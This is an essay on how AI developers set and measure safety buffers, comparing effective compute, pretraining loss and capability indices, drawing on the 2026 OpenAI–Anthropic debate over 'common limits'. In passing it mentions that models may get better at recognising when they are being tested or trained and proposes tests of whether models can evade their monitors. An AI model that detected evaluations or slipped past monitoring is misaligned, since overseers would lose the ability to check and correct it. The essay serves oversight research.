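Critics worry that people will believe a precise figure too readily. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments that tested this on national security professionals. In one set, participants read about proposed operations with uncertain outcomes. Contrary to what critics would predict, those who saw the chances in numbers were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering further information than those who saw them in words.

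When participants had to produce the estimates, however, those who answered in numbers were more overconfident than those who answered in words, especially if their estimates were poor to begin with. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser suggest that training might correct this.

In an AI company, testers produce the estimates and senior managers read them. The experiments therefore give managers a reason to ask for numbers and testers a reason to check their estimates against results. They also suggest that the danger is greatest when a team is bad at estimating and has no way to find that out, which may be true of anyone estimating how far away a capability is before it has appeared.

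Stating a range helps less than it could, because people usually make their ranges too narrow. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Soll and Klayman asked people for low and high estimates of unfamiliar quantities, such as the year of a historical event, with a stated level of confidence that the answer lay between them. The answer fell outside the range far more often than that confidence level implied. In some cases the ranges were only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

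Suppose a safety team estimates that its buffer is 6x, with a range of 3x to 12x, or a factor of two either side. If that range is only 40% as wide as it should be on a logarithmic scale, the correct range is a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7, either side, which is 1.1x to 34x. A team that thought its buffer was at least 3x may have almost none.

Companies might hesitate to publish a range as wide as 1.1x to 34x for fear of looking incompetent. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, in which admitting uncertainty reduced trust only slightly. Most of the reduction came when the uncertainty was expressed in words, so a company that publishes the range might lose less trust than one that writes "there is some uncertainty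 about the buffer".

### From forecasts to safety margins

The findings about how people interpret words apply most easily to AI safety, because two managers can understand "significantly" differently whether or not anyone ever finds out where the danger begins. The findings about overconfidence probably apply too, though the participants were judging military operations and general-knowledge questions, and had less at stake than a company with a launch date.

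The result on rounding is the hardest to apply to safety buffers. Tournament forecasters answered hundreds of questions and soon learned the outcomes. A safety team may never learn whether its buffer was really 6x, so it can't show that it has the skill that made precision worthwhile for those forecasters.

How much rounding worsens a margin depends on how accurate the estimate was. On a logarithmic scale, rounding to steps of width w adds about w²/12 to the average squared error. The table shows the effect for a team that rounds every estimate to the nearest of 1x, 3x, 10x and 30x.

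| Typical error of the original estimate | Typical error after rounding |
|---|---|
| A factor of 1.2 | A factor of 1.5 |
| A factor of 3 | A factor of 3.1 |
| A factor of 10 | A factor of 10.2 |

A team would lose a lot by rounding its buffer if it could estimate it to within 20%, but almost nothing if its typical error is a factor of 3. Even a factor of 3 is optimistic, given how far estimates of single techniques vary. With that much error, the team could reasonably write "somewhere around 3x to 10x", since a reader would learn very little about the danger from the choice between 4x and 6x. In this sense a 6x buffer is falsely precise, unlike a 4x testing interval.

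Building a record long enough to prove skill would take years. It takes about 70 cases with known outcomes to distinguish, with reasonable reliability, a team whose alarms fail 10% of the time from one whose alarms fail 20% of the time. A company that tests for three dangers after every 4x increase, at 9x growth a year, produces fewer than five such cases a year even if every outcome becomes known, so it would need about 15 years.

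Developers can get answers sooner by forecasting something they will soon observe. When Anthropic dropped its 6x buffer in 2024, it asked staff to predict how the model would perform on the same tasks in the next round of testing, and hoped to make these forecasts reliable enough to use in judging risk. A team could check each forecast within about six months, and could make dozens at once by predicting the score on every task separately. Scores on related tasks would tend to rise and fall together, so the forecasts would not all be independent, but the team would still learn much faster than it could from a buffer. The 2024 policy called the forecasts informal and didn't require staff to give them as probabilities or publish them. The July 2026 policy's detailed requirements for Risk Reports don't include forecasts of the next round's test results.

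## Would pretraining loss or a capability index be a better unit?

Anthropic gave up its 6x buffer because it couldn't predict how much additional effective compute would make a model dangerous. The problem may be the choice of compute as the unit rather than the use of a number. A developer could instead state its margin in pretraining loss or as a score on a capability index. In late 2026, leading scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how far to rely on loss.

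### What loss measures

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen, and a lower loss means better predictions. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", where researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do this for every token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. A model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

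When developers convert a fall in loss into effective compute, the result depends heavily on the curve they use. Suppose loss falls from 0.90 to 0.76, and the part of the loss above its lowest possible value shrinks by about a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute. The fall is equivalent to 14x more compute if that lowest value is 0.3, and 74x if it is 0.5. A developer that reports the two losses directly avoids this uncertainty.

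But a lower loss doesn't always mean a more accurate model, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose two models each choose between two options 100 times. One is right 80 times and always gives its choice a probability of 80%, for an average loss of 0.50. The other is right 85 times but always gives its choice a probability of 99%. Its 15 confident mistakes raise its average loss to 0.70, so it looks weaker by loss even though it is right more often.

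### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued on 22 November 2026 that people should track progress in prediction, which pretraining loss measures. His reason was that most methods for building AI systems only harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. He published OpenAI's own losses as a first step, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

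Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Each limit would come with a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He also wanted shared rules for evaluating such models by the time anyone first used them.

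OpenAI measured its models' losses on its own source code. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically assigned to the correct token.

| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
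|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.90 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 42% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki wrote that he didn't know what the capabilities in the last row would be, and that developers might not be testing for them yet. He also expected current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well by then, and models to get better at recognising when someone is testing or training them.

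### The sudden fall in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer at 0.76 would take 2.7 years to reach 0.70 at the earlier rate, but under five months at the later one. A buffer of 0.06 would therefore go out of date as easily as a buffer of 6x, because the developer still has to guess how fast progress will be.

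Pachocki seems to attribute the change to fundamental advances in pretraining, since he thinks a "similar avalanche" of them could come as soon as 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data.

Ord also pointed out that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so a test on code could exaggerate their progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) provides some evidence against this explanation. Ivanov measured the losses of models with public weights on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, using only material from after the models' training cutoffs. Losses on the three were closely correlated. OpenAI's models could still behave differently,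 and only OpenAI can run the same check on them.

OpenAI also may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced fewer and longer tokens, each would be harder to predict, and the uncorrected figures would understate how much OpenAI's pretraining improved between those two models. The tokenizer changed well before 2026, so this can't explain the acceleration.

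### Progress that loss doesn't show

Pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used the same data in a reply on 4 December. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on that index, so the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 19 months of progress at that pace. A developer that waited for loss to fall before testing again would have had no reason to test o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have near-identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

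A limit on loss can also block a less capable model and allow a more capable one. GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876, lower than o3's, but scores only 137 on the capability index. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit, using 19 reasoning models with public weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models behave the same way, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov thinks that might still be worthwhile.

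The effect could be smaller in practice, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would probably put more effort into later training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

### What Anthropic prefers

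Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He supported sharing it and published a curve covering models from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal ones. According to Faisal, readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

Kaplan found three faults with pretraining loss as the basis for a limit, including that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. In Kaplan's words, loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper ...". That is a serious weakness in a safety margin, because a developer needs evidence that its model can't yet do something dangerous.

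The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Kaplan also thought companies could cheat with almost no downside. He argued that a company could change its training in ways that worsened the loss without weakening the model.

His remaining objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies to pretrain smaller models and use more reinforcement learning, an approach he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A company could therefore stay within the limit and end up with a less safe model.

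Kaplan would add three measurements to loss:

- a score for general capability after all training, such as a capability index
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research

Outside auditors working inside each company would verify the results, including those for models that the public can't use. The measurements would support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new model that advances the frontier for AI research. Kaplan's main aim is to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, so his list fits that danger better than biological weapons. None of the three measurements would show how close a model was to helping a novice make such a weapon.

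### Different tokenizers

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 10. If one company's tokenizer divides the passage into 10 tokens and the other's into 14, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.71. A rule that stopped training when loss per token fell below 0.75 would stop only the second company.

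OpenAI staff replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment wasn't hard. They appear to be right about the adjustment, since companies could divide the total loss by the number of characters, which is the same for everyone, and Ivanov's analysis used a measure of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Davidmanheim still thought it unfair to leave other companies to explain why a rule needed adjusting.

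Companies would also need a shared text to measure loss on, because OpenAI's source code isn't available to its competitors. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble one. The third party would have to keep the text secret, since a model trained on it would have a misleadingly low loss.

### Cheating on a limit

Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, expected it to be easy to raise a model's loss while doing only trivial harm to the abilities that matter. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing it, but could still be extremely capable without using that letter.

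Davidmanheim conceded that sabotage of this kind would be simple, but thought loss was harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice blatant cheating, and suggest that auditors read the training code and data and retrain the model to recover hidden abilities. They are less confident about unclear cases. For example, a company might have a good technical reason to train its model to predict several tokens at once, even though this made the model's loss worse.

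An index has a similar weakness. A company that wanted a low score could leave out its model's best benchmarks or put little effort into elicitation. One way to uncover either kind of cheating would be to retrain the model, which takes skilled auditors with access to the weights.

Stein-Perlman also warns, as do Larsen and colleagues, that companies would keep discovering better methods while a limit was in force. Suppose the limit lasts a year, and in that time companies triple their available hardware and discover, but don't use, methods that would make training three times as efficient. The first model trained after the limit ends could have nine times the effective compute of the last model trained before it began, enough to cross a 6x buffer in a single step. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit because they value the extra time it would give, and they would like it to restrict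 research on better pretraining methods as well.

### Nobody predicted which abilities would appear

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reproduces part of Pachocki's list matching losses to abilities, which places the fluent conversation behind the first ChatGPT at 0.99. But Pachocki compiled the list after the models existed. A prediction written in 2023 that a loss of 0.76 would bring new mathematics would be better evidence that loss predicts abilities.

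Nobody seems to have answered Yudkowsky directly, though Pachocki conceded much of the point by saying he didn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. Larsen and colleagues reply to a similar worry, that loss has no clear connection to tests a developer can act on. They say this worry matters only for deciding when to impose a limit, and they would slow development immediately because alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate.

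That answer can justify a ceiling but not a safety buffer. Developers can set a ceiling at today's loss without knowing where any danger begins, but setting a buffer still requires a rough idea of where the danger begins, so Yudkowsky's objection applies fully to buffers.

### How a capability index works

A capability index avoids one fault of loss, since it measures finished models. Epoch AI's index uses the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which comes from item response theory, a way of analysing exams. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. A typical version of the formula is

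expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Analysts choose the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results.

Suppose a is 0.1 and a model has a capability of 150. It should score 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 130 and 27% on one of difficulty 160. If the next model reaches 160, those scores should rise to 95% and 50%. The same ten-point gain adds 7 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 23 on the harder one, so a raw average of scores can mislead.

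The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. Easy benchmarks from 2023 and hard ones from 2026 can share a scale as long as enough models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

But the spacing of the points depends on the formula. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. A buffer of ten index points could therefore represent different amounts of ability at different places on the scale. The post makes a similar criticism of loss.

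### Claude Mythos Preview and the trend

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for internal use. According to a companion page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Nobody can directly compare its scores with Epoch AI's because few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones.

Anthropic used the index to check whether its progress was speeding up. The scores of its best models through Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, followed a straight line that rose 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months later, scored about 5.8 points above that line, which put it five months ahead of the trend.

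If effective compute grows 9x and the index rises 13.6 points each year, a 6x buffer would equal about 11 points. The unexpected part of Mythos Preview's gain would have used up about half of that buffer, and the two months of normal progress would have used another fifth. A developer using an index-based buffer of that size would have had about three points left.

The size of the acceleration depends on where one assumes it began. If it began with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's progress sped up from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.9. If it began with Opus 4.6, progress sped up from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. Anthropic attributed the jump to human research but gave no details. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored only one point above the earlier trend, within the margin of error. The jump may have been specific to Mythos Preview, perhaps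 because it was a larger model. A developer that had extrapolated from the jump would have overestimated Opus 4.7's score.

The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's R&D and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the estimate as roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks. But the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x when METR included other companies' models. The 2x threshold is inside that range, so a reasonable analyst could place Anthropic above or below it.

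Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met it. Outsiders can't settle this by redoing the analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Comparing the three units

| Question | Effective compute | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
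|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer measure it before deployment? | Yes, even during training | Yes, even during pretraining | Yes, but the final score has to wait until training ends |
| Does it include later training? | Only if the developer calculates it from test scores | No | Yes |
| Can outsiders compare companies? | Only with a shared baseline and measure | Only with a shared text and a correction for tokenizers | Yes on public benchmarks, no on internal ones |
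| Does it locate a specific danger? | No | No | No, unless the benchmarks test for it |

An advantage of loss is that a developer can measure it repeatedly during pretraining and schedule dangerous-capability tests before the model is finished. A testing rule that combined loss with an index would catch both a sudden advance in pretraining, like OpenAI's in 2026, and gains like those from o1 and o3, which didn't show up in pretraining loss.

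The last row matters most for a safety buffer, and changing the unit doesn't help much with it. Like the weighted average in Anthropic's 2025 policy, a general index can hide a gain in one dangerous subject. Suppose an index gives equal weight to 300 benchmarks, ten of which test biology. If a new model scored 30 percentage points higher than the previous one on all ten and the same on the rest, its average would be only one percentage point higher.

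A developer could build a separate index for each danger, such as one based only on hacking tests. Because this method puts models and tasks on one scale, the developer could in principle place a dangerous task on the scale and measure how far its latest model is from that point. But the developer can't estimate a task's difficulty this way if every model fails the task, since any sufficiently high value fits the results.

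The developer might still be able to defend a minimum distance. Suppose the latest model fails a dangerous task 50 times out of 50. At the 95% confidence level, its true success rate could be as high as 5.8%. If *a* is 0.1, as in the earlier example, the model is at least 28 points short of succeeding half the time, which is about two years of progress at 13.6 points a year. If *a* is 0.3, the minimum is 9 points, or about eight months. The developer can't measure *a* for that task until models begin to succeed at it, so it would have to use a value from similar tasks and explain why they were similar enough.
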